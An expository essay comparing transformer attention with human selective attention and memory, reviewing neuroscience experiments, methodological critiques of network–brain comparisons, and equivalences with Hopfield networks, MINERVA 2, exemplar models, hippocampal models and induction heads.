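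Transformers have other limits. Each model has a maximum input length and, as Shalizi notes, cannot use anything further back than that. An item's weight can also shrink as the number of other items grows. An item with a score of 5 gets 99% of the weight when there are two others with scores of 0, but only 1.5% when there are 10,000. It would then need a score of about 14 to get 99%. Like people, small transformers also make more errors on the N-back test of working memory when they must compare each item with one further back. Such limits could produce mistakes that look human, but these would have the same cause as the gorilla result only if the network had failed to process the gorilla in the first place.

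A story also contains far more words than anyone can hold in mind. Tikochinski, Goldstein and colleagues (2025), in *Incremental accumulation of linguistic context in artificial and biological neural networks*, argue that the brain builds up context gradually and that language models combine it in a fundamentally different way. If so, the brain cannot usually compare a new word with every earlier word individually, as a transformer does.

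People also need time to move their attention. Carta, Aličković and colleagues (2026) used EEG to track this process in *Competing speech streams are simultaneously represented in the human cortex*. Their 24 listeners heard two TED talks from loudspeakers on the left and right, with 16 people babbling behind them. An arrow on a screen showed which talk to follow and changed direction every 15 to 30 seconds.

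After the arrow changed, the brain's tracking of the new talker began to rise before its tracking of the old one began to fall, so listeners briefly tracked both. The analysis left out three listeners whose EEG did not show a reliable switch, and when they were included, the difference in timing was no longer statistically significant. The exact length of the overlap is unknown because the method averages the EEG over several seconds.

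The same experiment tested what listeners do with the words they have already heard. Carta and colleagues used a language model to estimate how uncertain the next word was, given four versions of the context:

- everything the current talker had said, including the parts the listener ignored
- only the parts of the current talk that the listener had attended to
- everything the listener had attended to, from either talk
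- only the words since the latest switch

The team expected one of the versions that tracked attention and kept a long context to predict the EEG best. Instead, the last version did, as if listeners started afresh after each switch. Its advantage was small, around a tenth of a standard deviation. When the team used surprisal (the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the word that actually came), the last version clearly beat only the first. The last version's uncertainty may also partly reflect the effort of switching rather than a discarded context, because with so little context it is highest just after a switch and then declines.

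Either way, selective attention affected which words served as context. The language model did not select the context itself, so the researchers had to test four possible choices. A transformer could perhaps learn to select it if its input included both talks and the arrows. Its attention operation would then weight words according to the latest arrow.

A transformer's shifts of attention would still differ from a listener's. When it generates text, the weights can jump from one end of the input to the other between one token and the next. The attention formula has no term for the previous weights, so a large shift takes no more computation or time than a small one. A transformer could learn to imitate a gradual switch, but the difference is one of principle, because the delay in people results from how the brain works.

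### From selection to action

Averaging is most clearly a problem when an animal has to move. *No one knows what attention is* (Hommel, Chapman and colleagues, 2019) traces selection back to the tectum, a midbrain structure that turned early vertebrates away from threats and towards food. An animal with a predator on each side can average the two escape directions and get away from both. But if it sees food 30 degrees to the left and 30 degrees to the right, averaging takes it straight ahead and it misses both. Circuits for approaching things therefore need a winner-take-all process, in which the neurons for one target suppress those for the others.

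The mammalian version of the tectum is the superior colliculus, which helps to direct the eyes, head and hands. *Neuronal Features of Visual Attention in the Mouse Superior Colliculus* notes that in monkeys it also plays a causal role in covert attention, which is attention without movement. Researchers believe this role grew out of an older one, choosing targets to turn towards. According to *Neuronal modulation in the mouse superior colliculus during covert visual selective attention*, attention in the cortex seems to regulate how well the brain processes what is at a location, while researchers have linked circuits below the cortex to weighting locations and suppressing distractors.

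Preparing to act also changes what people notice. Hommel and colleagues cite an experiment in which preparing to grasp made people better at detecting an object of an odd size, while preparing to point made them better at detecting one in an odd place. People also see more accurately at the spot they are about to reach for, even when they don't move their eyes.

Transformer attention averages values, whereas the tectum has to choose one direction. Averaging matters less in a network than it would in a fish hunting prey, because a value is a long vector rather than a single direction. An average of two such vectors can preserve information about both, and a later layer can separate them. A language model also has to choose, since it can produce only one token at a time. It does this after the last layer, outside transformer attention, by turning its scores into probabilities and usually drawing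 one token at random according to them. Attention therefore differs in principle from the tectal circuit, but the difference is smaller when the whole network is compared with the whole animal.

### One job or several?

The answers so far differ from function to function, as Hommel and colleagues would expect. They argue that researchers apply the word "attention" to too many abilities for one mechanism to explain, including searching for a target, doing two tasks at once and staying alert. They also argue that researchers use the word both for what they want to explain and for the explanation. For example, saying that people respond faster at a cued place because they attend to it explains little if attending just means responding better there.

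Hommel and colleagues give the posterior parietal cortex, a region towards the back of the brain, as one example. Neuroscientists have argued for decades about whether it serves attention or the intention to act. Hommel and colleagues think the question is badly posed, because the region controls goal-directed action and what researchers call attention is one result of that control. They recommend dropping the term "attention" and explaining each selection process separately.

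Ruth Rosenholtz, a vision scientist at NVIDIA, has similar doubts. She banned the word "attention" in her laboratory for a year, according to symposium abstracts in the Vision Sciences Society's *Attention*. *Attention is doing just fine! Just don't take it too seriously* (2025), a commentary on her view, counters that the loose concept has been useful to research and that a single definition can mislead a field.

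If Hommel and colleagues are right, there is no single mechanism of attention for transformers to have or lack. Researchers could only compare transformer attention with particular processes, such as winner-take-all selection in the tectum or the weighting of features in visual cortex. A match with one would be little evidence of a match with the others. The warning about circular explanations applies to networks too. Saying that a transformer resolved a pronoun because it attended to the right noun explains something only if "attended" refers to the equation and its effects.

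The philosopher Wayne Wu thinks researchers know what attention is. In *Attention*, an entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Wu (2024) describes it as something agents do, for example when they search a crowd for a friend they want to signal to. In the abstract of his talk *Does Anyone Know What Attention Is?*, he defines attention as "selection for the guidance of behavior", connects the definition to Marr's account of explanation, and argues that attention researchers already accept it. Posner's experiment fits this definition well, since the arrow changed how quickly volunteers could act on what they saw.

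Wu defines attention by a single function, selecting information to guide behaviour, which many mechanisms might perform. By that standard, an attention head that links a verb to its subject is not itself attending, any more than a single neuron in V4 is, but the network as a whole might be. A language model that finds the relevant clause in a contract and uses it to answer a question has selected information to guide its behaviour, if producing an answer counts as behaviour and the model counts as an agent. Even then, the model and the brain would share a function but not necessarily an algorithm.

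## Do the different aims and methods of neuroscience and machine learning defeat the comparison?

Engineers developed transformer attention to translate text well on the computers they had, while neuroscientists study selective attention to find out how an evolved organ works. The two groups also collect different evidence and judge their models by different standards. Some critics conclude that a transformer can reveal little about the brain, however closely its output matches human data.

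### Different aims

An engineer keeps a change to a network if it makes the network more accurate, faster or cheaper to run, whether or not neurons could do the same. The Transmitter's *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence* describes how this has made the two fields diverge. Artificial networks began with ideas from neuroscience, such as storing information in the strengths of connections. Transformers then overtook recurrent networks, which carry information from one moment to the next as brain circuits do.

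The essay calls transformers surprisingly powerful and very unlike brains. They have no internal activity that unfolds over time. For example, ChatGPT cannot wait ten seconds before answering a question unless it runs a separate program to measure the time. The essay predicts that AI and neuroscience will keep diverging, because a system does not have to work like a brain to be intelligent.

Research on vision gives some support to Neuroskeptic's reply that engineers may have built a brain-like model by accident anyway. In *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, Cao and Yamins (2021) discuss convolutional networks that learned to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. These networks predicted the firing of neurons in monkeys' visual cortex better than earlier models did, even though they were not trained on brain data. Computer-vision researchers who knew hardly anything about neuroscience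 built the best of these networks to win image-classification contests.

Cao and Yamins explain this result with their "contravariance principle", that harder tasks have fewer solutions. Many different networks can tell a square from a circle on a grey background, but far fewer can recognise a thousand kinds of object in cluttered photographs, so any two that can are more likely to work alike. Engineers and evolution could therefore arrive at similar solutions despite their different aims, if the task was hard and much the same for both.

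Cao and Yamins accept that this will not always happen. A brain has to grow, run on limited energy and use only the proteins its genes can produce, and these constraints may lead to solutions that no engineer would choose. The principle also suggests that networks should become more like brains as they get better at a hard task, but the evidence from vision is mixed. The 2023 commentary *Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data* reports that networks' strategies diverge further from people's as the networks grow larger and more accurate. However, *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision* (Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) cites a study in which networks trained on much larger datasets made errors more like people's, though a substantial gap remained.

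The difference in aims therefore does not rule out the comparison, but it does mean that a better language model is not automatically a better model of the brain.

### Different methods

Researchers can read every weight in a transformer and switch off individual attention heads to see what changes. In an example from *Mechanistic?* (2024), a language model that reads "ABABA" can predict that "B" comes next because some heads search for an earlier "A" and others attend to the token that followed it. Researchers can test this explanation by disabling those heads.

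Neuroscientists have no such access to a brain. Implanted electrodes reach a tiny fraction of its neurons, and electrodes on the scalp pick up the combined activity of very many. Neuroscientists can intervene only crudely. Lindsay describes experiments that stimulated the frontal eye field too weakly to move the eyes and produced effects similar to those of covert attention. In others, inactivating the superior colliculus impaired attention. Such experiments show that a region contributes to selective attention, but not what calculation it performs.

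Researchers have less access to the brain than to a transformer, which makes hypotheses about the brain harder to test but not untestable. As The Transmitter points out, access to every weight has not made transformers easy to understand either. But that access helps the comparison, because researchers can work out exactly what a transformer predicts before they turn to the brain.

Differences in training are a more serious problem. A language model learns from far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, while a child learns from much less language and from seeing, touching and moving. In a commentary published with Bowers and colleagues' paper, Heleen Slagter argues that passive learning may be why networks rely on features that people ignore. She cites a 1963 experiment in which kittens that could not control their own movements did not develop depth perception.

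If a transformer and a person distribute attention differently, the cause could be their experience rather than their mechanism. Researchers can investigate this by training networks of the same design on different material, including amounts of language closer to what a child hears. Giving a network a body is harder, though the difficulty is practical.

The fields also measure success differently. Engineers mostly want good performance, while neuroscientists want to understand the brain as well as predict it. Chirimuuta argues in *Prediction versus Understanding in Computationally Enhanced Neuroscience* that models which predict neural activity more accurately tend to give scientists less understanding. Transformers fit this description only partly, because the attention equation is short and clear, although the trained network around it is hard to understand.

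### Free choices

Anyone who compares transformer attention with human data has to make choices that the attention equation leaves open. They must pick a layer, a head and how much earlier text to give the network. They also need a rule that links attention weights to the data. For example, a high weight on a word might predict that people look at it for longer, return to it more often or show a stronger brain response to it.

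Suppose a model has 12 layers with 12 heads each, and none of the heads is related to how people read. A researcher tests all 144 heads against reading times and counts a head as a success if its result would occur by chance no more than 5% of the time. If the tests are independent, the researcher should expect 144 × 0.05 = 7.2 successes. The probability of at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁴⁴, which is over 99.9%.

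A paper that described only the seven successful heads could make them look like a discovery. Trying each head with two context lengths and three linking rules would take 864 tests, and about 43 would succeed by chance.

Heads in a real network are not independent, because they all work on the same text. The expected number of chance successes is still 7.2, but they tend to come in groups, so one study might find none and another twenty. Several successful heads in the same layer are therefore weaker evidence than they seem.

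One remedy is a stricter threshold. The Bonferroni correction divides 5% by the number of tests, which for 144 heads gives about 0.035%. The chance of even one false success is then just under 5%. But a strict threshold can miss real but weak effects.

Another remedy is to use half the participants to choose the best head, context length and linking rule, then test that single combination on the other half. This also gives a fairer estimate of the size of the effect. With 100 independent measurements and 144 heads unrelated to them, the strongest correlation would typically be about 0.28, positive or negative. In new data, the same head's correlation would average zero. The held-out data must be independent of the data used to make the choice, however, so it is not enough to divide neighbouring moments of one brain recording between the two sets.

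A network's ranking also depends on the choice of dataset. Bowers and colleagues examined Brain-Score, a public ranking of how well networks predict brain activity and behaviour in vision. It included two sets of recordings from the striate cortex, and networks' scores on the two sets correlated at only 0.42. One network was in the top 10 on the first set and outside the top 110 on the second.

Being free to make these choices can also protect a hypothesis from failure. If one head does not match the data, a researcher can always try another or attribute the mismatch to the linking rule. Researchers can prevent both problems by fixing their choices in advance, so this objection is a reason to improve the experiments rather than abandon the comparison.

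### What a good prediction proves

A head could pass all these checks and still predict human data for the wrong reason. For example, a head that gives more weight to recent words might match any human measure that also depends on how recent a word is. Held-out data would not reveal this, because recency would affect both the head and the human measure there too.

Guest and Martin argue that researchers commit the fallacy of affirming the consequent because they reverse a conditional. Researchers reason as if a model that matches human data must do what people do, but the correct conditional is that a model that does what people do will match the data. Logically, a failed match can therefore rule a model out, but a successful one cannot prove it right. *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century* (2023) applies the same reasoning to language models, including to negative results. In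 practice, a failed match is less decisive, because the rule used to link the model to the data might be wrong.

Guest and Martin accept that network models can be highly useful. They recommend, among other things, treating a match as part of an inference to the best explanation. They acknowledge that this inference has the same logical form as the fallacy, but it is reasonable if there are several good explanations to choose from. They doubt that the field has those explanations yet.

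How much a match should count depends on how likely it would be if the brain worked in some other way. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 10% chance that the brain uses something like transformer attention, and that a match would be 90% likely if it does. If a match would be 80% likely even with a different mechanism, finding one raises the researcher's confidence from 10% to only 11%. If a match would be just 10% likely with a different mechanism, finding one raises that confidence to 50%.

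Bowers and colleagues argue that the usual comparisons in vision research are closer to the uninformative kind. Benchmarks such as Brain-Score average a network's performance over many images that differ in shape, colour, texture and other features. One of the studies in Brain-Score compared photographs with line drawings to find out whether networks use shape to recognise objects. The benchmark combines the results for both types of image into one score, so the score doesn't test whether networks use shape.

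Members of the same team showed that a good score can be misleading. They used a method that measures how differently a system responds to each pair of images, then correlates the differences in a network with those in a brain. They trained a network on photographs with small patches of pixels added. The position of a patch revealed the object's category, and the network learned to rely on the patches.

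Moving the patches could raise or lower the network's similarity to monkey inferior temporal cortex. The similarity score rose when categories that produced similar responses in the monkeys also had patches in similar positions. With the best arrangement, the network scored about as well as one trained on ordinary photographs, although monkeys do not recognise objects by such patches.

Bowers and colleagues recommend controlled experiments, which change one thing at a time, and especially severe tests, which a false model would probably fail. Error Statistics' *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (2026) describes a network that appeared to classify objects as well as people did. When experimenters swapped an object's upper and lower parts, people changed their answers and the network did not. The post also quotes researchers who say such tests are scarce because peer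 review rewards studies that highlight similarities.

### The replies

DiCarlo, Yamins and colleagues (2023), in *Let's move forward*, reply that Bowers and colleagues dispute the leading models of vision without offering alternatives. They defend public benchmarks and are adding new comparisons with people to them. They consider it unconstructive to build a separate model for each phenomenon. Op de Beeck and Bracci (2023) likewise value deep networks as a general framework that can cover many psychological findings.

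The complaint about alternatives is only partly fair. Bowers and colleagues name two older models that explain a range of experiments on how people recognise objects by their parts. But those models cannot take a photograph as input, and DiCarlo and colleagues consider that ability a prerequisite for understanding human vision. A theory of vision should eventually work on real images, though a model that cannot do so yet may still be right about one part of the process.

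Shared benchmarks and controlled experiments are compatible, as long as the benchmark reports the result of each manipulation. Michael Spratling, another commentator on the paper, expects that researchers would eventually reduce the new experiments to a single number so that they could rank the models again.

Cao and Yamins offer a fuller defence by setting out when a network explains a brain and does not merely predict it. They start from a rule proposed by the philosophers David Kaplan and Carl Craver, which is that the parts of a model must correspond to parts of the real mechanism, and the dependencies between them to real causes. They then add two requirements:

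- The model must be runnable, meaning that it performs the task itself on new inputs of the kind the brain receives.
- Researchers must match the model to a brain in the same way that they match one animal's brain to another's.

The second requirement addresses the objection that researchers merely fit networks to data. No two monkeys have identical neurons, so neuroscientists often predict a neuron in one monkey from a weighted sum of neurons in another. Cao and Yamins allow only the same freedom when mapping a network to a brain. In inferior temporal cortex, the best network's predictions correlated with the recordings at about 0.7, compared with an unpublished estimate of about 0.8 for predictions from one monkey to another.

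They agree with Guest and Martin that accurate prediction alone does not make a network an explanation. One seven-layer network reproduces the input and output of a single cortical neuron very well, but they call it curve-fitting because its layers do not correspond to anything inside the cell.

They disagree about how much evidence a difficult prediction provides. Only a tiny fraction of possible models would predict thousands of neural responses correctly, so Cao and Yamins argue that success would be almost miraculous if the network had nothing important in common with the brain. They cite controls in which untrained networks and the wrong layers of trained ones did worse. The pixel patches weaken the argument because they show that a network can score well by obviously different means, so a match is strong evidence only if the experiment has ruled out such shortcuts.

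### Objections in principle

*Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning* (2024) argues that multiple realisability, the idea that a mental capacity can run on many kinds of hardware, does not rule out the comparison. Neuroscience and network models can still inform psychology, and the possibility of different mechanisms is a reason to look for experiments that would tell them apart.

A more serious objection comes from people who defend neural networks as models of the brain. Cao and Yamins doubt that brains have anything like Marr's algorithmic level, with simple steps and variables that make psychological sense. They think evolution and learning can produce a working system even if there is no short description of how it works. If they are right, a transformer might be a good model of the brain as a whole, but it would be a mistake to look in the brain for queries, keys and values.

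That would defeat the claim of a shared algorithm, but it is a conjecture about brains and may not hold everywhere. Cao and Yamins themselves describe a short equation that captures much of how neurons in the striate cortex respond to edges, although trained networks now predict those neurons better. Experiments have to establish whether selective attention also has a simple description.

The objection about time holds in principle, but only against comparisons with reaction times or the timing of brain signals. The attention equation contains no durations, so it cannot predict that a misleading arrow will slow a volunteer in Posner's task by 31 milliseconds. To make such a comparison, researchers must also assume how long each step takes. A match would then support the equation and the assumption together, and a mismatch could result from an error in either.

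## Is transformer attention a better model of human memory than of human attention?

Transformer attention compares a query with stored items and returns a mixture of what the best matches contain. This is more like recalling a name on seeing a face than following one voice in a noisy room. Some objections to transformer attention as a model of selective attention are no longer convincing when it is treated as a model of memory. For example, retrieving a memory does not require choosing a direction to move in, and people often blend one memory with another.

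### Retrieving a memory from part of it

A computer normally finds stored data by its address, a number that gives the location and does not depend on the content. In a content-addressable memory, part of the content is enough to find the rest, as when a few notes bring back a whole song.

The best-known model of such a memory is the network the physicist John Hopfield described in 1982. Each memory is a pattern of 1s and −1s across a set of units. The network stores a pattern by strengthening the connections between units that have the same value in it and weakening the others. To retrieve the pattern, a user sets the units to a cue, such as a damaged copy, and each unit then repeatedly takes the value that its connections favour. These changes lower a quantity called the energy, and stored patterns lie at its low points, so the network tends to settle into a stored pattern that resembles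 the cue.

But stored patterns interfere with one another. In *Hopfield Networks is All You Need*, Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues (2020) put the original network's capacity at about 0.138 patterns per unit if small errors are acceptable, or about 9 patterns for 64 units. Later versions changed the energy function so that close matches count for much more. One can store about 2^(d/2) patterns in d units, or roughly 4 billion in 64 units, though at that limit a cue has to match the stored pattern almost perfectly.

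Ramsauer and colleagues extended this version to patterns made of any numbers, not just 1 and −1. Let the stored patterns x₁, x₂ and so on be the columns of a matrix X, let ξ be the cue, and let β be a positive number that sets how sharply the network favours close matches. Leaving out constants, the energy is

E(ξ) = −(1/β) log Σᵢ exp(β xᵢᵀξ) + ½ ξᵀξ

The first term is low when the cue strongly matches a stored pattern, and the second stops ξ from growing without limit. At a low point the slope of the energy is zero. The slope of the first term is −X softmax(βXᵀξ) and the slope of the second is ξ, so they cancel when ξ equals X softmax(βXᵀξ). Ramsauer and colleagues turn this condition into a rule for updating the cue:

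ξ_new = X softmax(βXᵀξ)

This has the form of transformer attention, with the cue as the query. The stored patterns are the keys inside the softmax, where the network compares them with the cue, and the values outside it, where the network averages them. Setting β to 1/√d_k gives the transformer's scaling.

Suppose the network stores the patterns (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the cue is (0.8, 0.2). The dot products are 0.8 and 0.2, and the result depends on β:

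| β | Weight on (1, 0) | Weight on (0, 1) | After one update | After many updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.35 | (0.65, 0.35) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| 10 | 0.998 | 0.002 | (0.998, 0.002) | almost exactly (1, 0) |

With β at 10, the network retrieves the first memory in a single step. With β at 1, it produces a blend, and repeating the update worsens the blend until nothing of the cue remains. Ramsauer and colleagues also found blending in trained transformers, where heads in the first layers mostly averaged over all the tokens and heads in higher layers averaged over some of them. Much of transformer attention therefore blends memories instead of retrieving a single one.

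*Hopfield-Fenchel-Young Networks* (2024) limits the exact equivalence to a single attention head without learned projection matrices. Ramsauer and colleagues add these matrices for queries and keys, but they compute values from the keys, whereas a transformer computes values directly from the tokens. A transformer layer also applies the update only once, and the next layer has different matrices, so the network does not settle into a stored memory as Hopfield's does.

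### Older equations from psychology

In 1984 the psychologist Douglas Hintzman published MINERVA 2, a model in which every experience leaves its own trace, a list of features. A cue activates all the traces at once, each by the cube of its similarity to the cue. The model then returns what Hintzman called the echo, the sum of the traces weighted by their activations. *A Neuro-mimetic Realization of the Common Model of Cognition via Hebbian Learning* (2023) presents this equation alongside those for Hopfield networks and transformers. Like the exponential in softmax, cubing gives disproportionately more weight to the traces most similar to the cue. Similarities of 0.8 and 0.2 become 0.512 and 0.008, so the first trace counts 64 times as much as the second.

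Unlike softmax, MINERVA 2 does not divide the activations by their total. The total therefore rises when more traces match the cue, or match it better, and serves as the model's measure of the cue's familiarity. Softmax removes this information, because its weights add up to 1 whether or not anything matches. The activations in MINERVA 2 can also be negative, and each trace serves as both key and value.

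Robert Nosofsky's exemplar model, also from the 1980s, describes how people sort objects into categories. It assumes people store every example they have seen. The similarity between a new object and a stored example is exp(−c × distance), where c sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. The probability of choosing category A is the total similarity to the examples of A, divided by the total similarity to all examples. This is a weighted average in which the examples are the keys and the category labels are the values (1 for A, 0 for any other category).

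The remaining difference is that Nosofsky's model uses distance where a transformer uses a dot product. For a query q and key k, the squared distance is |q|² + |k|² − 2q·k. If all the keys have the same length, the first two terms are the same for every key and cancel when the weights are divided by their total. A version of the model that uses squared distance then gives the same weights as softmax.

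Nosofsky's model also contains a part that he called attention, which sets how much each dimension, such as colour or size, counts towards the distance. Someone who learns that only colour matters gives colour more weight and size less. In a transformer, the learned query and key matrices do this job. A transformer's attention weights instead resemble the part of Nosofsky's model that retrieves memories.

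Gershman, Fiete and Irie (2025), in *Key-value memory in the brain*, show that a single equation covers many such models. They differ in how they measure similarity and in the function that exaggerates the differences between good and poor matches:

| Model | Similarity | From similarity to weight | What it returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopfield, 1982 | Dot product | No change | Sum of the patterns, with each number then set to 1 or −1 |
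| MINERVA 2 | Dot product divided by the number of relevant features | Cube | Sum of the traces |
| Nosofsky's exemplar model | Distance | Exponential, divided by the total | Average of the category labels |
| Transformer attention | Scaled dot product | Exponential, divided by the total | Average of separately computed values |

The hypothesis that people retrieve memories by weighted similarity does not depend on the success of transformers, because psychologists proposed it to explain experiments on people. Theories of reading use a related idea, cue-based retrieval.

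### Links to the cerebellum and hippocampus

Some equivalences connect transformer attention to particular parts of the brain. *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory*, by Bricken and Pehlevan, compares attention with a model that Pentti Kanerva published in 1988. In Kanerva's model, memories are long strings of 0s and 1s, and neurons have fixed addresses scattered among the possible strings. The model writes each memory into every neuron whose address differs from the memory's address in at most d digits. To retrieve a memory, it averages the contents of the neurons whose addresses are within d digits of the cue.

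The closer a memory's address is to the cue, the more neurons the two share and the more the memory counts in the average. Bricken and Pehlevan show that the number of shared neurons falls roughly exponentially with distance, so the weights in the average resemble those of a softmax. The match requires vectors of equal length and a suitable β, and is good only for memories near the cue. A memory more than 2d digits away shares no neurons with the cue and gets a weight of exactly zero, which softmax never gives.

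To find out whether real networks meet these conditions, Bricken and Pehlevan examined transformers that make all queries and keys the same length and learn β during training. Across five translation tasks, β ended up between 10 and 25, within the range that Kanerva's model would need for purposes such as storing as many memories as possible or coping with very noisy cues. The test is lenient because the distances required for those purposes range from 5 to 15 digits out of 64. The calculation also assumes that memories are random, but the vectors in a language model are not.

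Kanerva's model fits some of the wiring of the cerebellum, a brain structure best known for its role in movement. But the link most relevant to memory for events is with the hippocampal formation (the hippocampus and neighbouring cortex). *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) argues that transformers resemble this region in function, though not in anatomy, because both bind separate elements together and retrieve context from partial cues.

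Whittington, Warren and Behrens (2021) make the comparison mathematically in *Relating transformers to models and neural representations of the hippocampal formation*. They trained a transformer to predict what it would observe while moving around a grid. Suppose it observes a cat, goes north to a dog, east to a frog, south to a pig and then west. It should predict the cat, even if it has never gone west from the pig, because the four moves bring it back to where it started.

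The modified transformer differed from an ordinary one in two ways. Its queries and keys came only from a code for position, and its values came only from what it had observed, so it could retrieve what it had seen at a place by returning there. It also computed each new position code from the last one and the direction of movement, whereas an ordinary transformer assigns positions in a fixed order.

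After training, units in the position code were active at regularly spaced locations, much like grid cells in the entorhinal cortex, which lies next to the hippocampus. The attention weights behaved like place cells, hippocampal neurons that fire in one part of an environment. Their spatial pattern also changed at random in a new environment, although the change in real place cells is not entirely random.

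The grid-like units are weak evidence about attention, because earlier recurrent networks without it had developed them too. Whittington and colleagues rest their case on algebra instead, using the Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine, an existing neuroscience model of the hippocampal formation. This model stores pairings of place and observation in its connections. One step of its retrieval process gives

retrieved observation = α (gGᵀ) X

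where g is the current position, the rows of G are earlier positions, the rows of X are what the model observed there, and α is a constant. This is transformer attention without the softmax. It also assumes that two extra sets of weights in the original model are constant, which Whittington and colleagues think likely.

The comparison with the hippocampus is harder to apply to language than to navigation, because people with severe hippocampal damage can still speak and understand language, which is what transformers do best. Whittington and colleagues suggest that the cortex may have its own short-term memory neurons that play the same role. If so, the hippocampus cannot be the only place to look for transformer attention in the brain.

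### Separate keys and values

Most of the psychological models return the same features they use to find a memory. Gershman and colleagues argue that the brain separates the features used for search from the content retrieved, as a book separates its index from its text. The keys, like index entries, have to be easy to tell apart, while the values, like the text, have to be accurate. The researchers propose that the hippocampus stores the keys and the neocortex, the brain's large outer layer, stores the values.

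One line of evidence comes from rats that learned to expect a shock in one of two settings. A day later they froze only in that setting, but after a week they froze in both. Briefly returning the rats to the original setting restored the distinction, except in rats with hippocampal damage. Gershman and colleagues interpret the reminder as a precise cue that activates the right key.

They also argue that people mostly forget because they cannot retrieve a memory, not because it is gone. In a 1970 experiment by Richard Shiffrin, people studied a series of word lists and then had to recall the second-to-last one. Their recall depended on the length of that list and not on the length of the last one, as if words on the same list competed with one another. If new words had simply pushed out old ones, a longer last list should have made recall worse.

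A third kind of evidence is that people can often judge whether they would recognise an answer they cannot recall. They can also report that they know an answer before they can produce it. Gershman and colleagues suggest that in these cases people detect a match between query and key without retrieving the value.

This fits separate keys, but it does not fit softmax particularly well. A feeling of knowing requires a measure of how well the cue matched, which softmax removes and MINERVA 2 keeps. A transformer can work around this. *Emergence of the Primacy Effect in Structured State-Space Models* (2025) describes one that had to classify whether an item had appeared before. Its attention weights would concentrate on one item if the probe matched and spread almost evenly if it did not, and later steps could use the difference.

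But finding the right item is not enough for recognition. *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory* (2026) examines a one-layer transformer that must judge whether a letter matches the one N places earlier. If its attention weights depend only on position, its average output is the same for matches and mismatches, even when the weights pick out the right letter precisely. To tell matches from mismatches, the network needs either weights that also depend on the letters themselves or more layers to compare them.

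Unlike people, the same transformers keep every input within their context in full, without decay, and the one in the item-recognition task made no errors. This difference may matter less than it seems if human forgetting is mainly a failure of retrieval, but a network that never fails to retrieve still does not explain forgetting. Gershman and colleagues describe their links between brain and machine as speculative and call for more direct experiments.

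### Induction heads and free recall

The most detailed comparison with human memory concerns *induction heads*, the attention heads mentioned earlier that continue a repeated sequence. After "light cat table water light cat", for example, they make "table" more likely to come next. In one version, this takes two attention heads in different layers:

1. At the second "cat", a head in an earlier layer searches for the same word and finds the first "cat". It copies that word's position into the vector at the second "cat".
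2. A head in a later layer uses this position to form its query, which matches the key of the word immediately after it, "table".
3. The later head adds the value from "table" to the vector at the second "cat", which raises the probability that the model will produce "table".

In the other version, the earlier head labels every word with the word before it. The later head then searches for a word labeled "cat" and finds "table".

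*Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (Li, Benna and colleagues, 2024) compares these heads with the way people recall a list. In a free-recall experiment, people study words one at a time and then name them in any order. After recalling one word, they tend to recall a nearby word on the list, more often the one after it than the one before it.

The contextual maintenance and retrieval model explains these habits with a slowly changing mental context. When a person studies word i, the context becomes

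tᵢ = ρtᵢ₋₁ + βtᵢᴵᴺ

Here tᵢ₋₁ is the previous context, tᵢᴵᴺ is the context the new word retrieves, β sets how far the context moves, and ρ keeps the vector at a constant length. Words studied close together become linked to similar contexts. Recalling a word brings back the context it was studied in, which then cues the words studied near it.

Li and colleagues show that this process can be written as two attention steps, like those in the list above. In the first, the word is the query, the studied words are the keys and their contexts are the values. In the second, the context is the query, earlier contexts are the keys and words are the values. The match is not exact, because these steps use the similarities directly as weights, without a softmax, and the model updates its context one word at a time, while a transformer processes all positions at once.

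To test the resemblance, the team gave language models a sequence of random tokens twice. For each head, they grouped the pre-softmax attention scores by how far each earlier token was from the current token's first appearance, then averaged each group. They fitted the memory model to these averages by adjusting four of its parameters, and called the remaining error the CMR distance. As a baseline, they fitted a bell curve with the same number of parameters.

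The memory model fitted far better. Across 12 language models, the average error for the 20 strongest induction heads was 0.11 with the memory model and 1.0 with the bell curve. For the top 200 heads, the errors were 0.12 and 0.97. The fitted values of β were also in a similar range to people's.

This is good evidence that the curves have a similar shape, but weaker evidence of a shared mechanism. Induction heads by definition attend to the word that followed an earlier copy of the current word, so choosing the strongest heads guarantees a peak there. Only the way attention falls off around that peak is informative, and a bell curve is a weak comparison for it. The memory model also fitted a head that attended mainly to the earlier copies themselves, which is not an induction head and does not resemble human recall. Because the model can fit such different curves, each good fit is weaker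 evidence for it.

Li and colleagues also switched off the 10% of heads with the lowest CMR distance and tested the models on ordinary web text. In most models, this reduced the ability to use earlier text to predict later words more than switching off the same number of random heads did. The heads are therefore useful, but, as the team acknowledges, the experiment cannot show that they are useful because they resemble human recall.

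### Recognition and retrieval cues

Behavioural experiments can compare people and language models without looking at individual attention heads. In *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models*, Cao, Schooler and Zafarani (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 lists of facts pairing people with places, then asked it to distinguish these facts from new combinations of the same people and places. Human memory for such a fact gets worse as more facts share its person or place, which psychologists call the fan effect.

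The model showed the effect too. With 32 facts, accuracy fell from 99.1% when each person and place appeared once to 91.5% when each appeared twice. A larger experiment used invented names for objects and locations, which appeared from 1 to 20 times. The model recognised at least 97% of the studied pairs at both ends of this range, but the share of new combinations it wrongly accepted rose from 16.9% at one appearance to 52.5% at 20.

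This pattern of errors helps to distinguish between theories. In ACT-R, an influential general model of cognition, a cue divides its activation among all the facts linked to it, so studied facts should become harder to recognise as more facts share a cue. Models such as MINERVA 2 add up a probe's similarity to everything in memory, so a new combination of parts should seem more familiar the more often those parts were studied. GPT-4.1's errors fit this second prediction. People have shown both patterns. In one experiment, only false recognition rose consistently, from 9% to 22%. In another, it rose from 3% to 7% while correct recognition fell from 98% to 90%.

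Other results fit human memory less well. The model's accuracy fell as lists grew longer, which Cao and colleagues count as a similarity because longer lists also impair human recall. But they tested recognition, and they note that list length has little or no effect on human recognition in well-controlled experiments. The model also classified only 11.4% of unstudied words closely related to a studied list as studied, compared with 5.3% of other unstudied words. In the classic human experiments, people misidentified such related words as studied about as often as they correctly recognized words they had studied.

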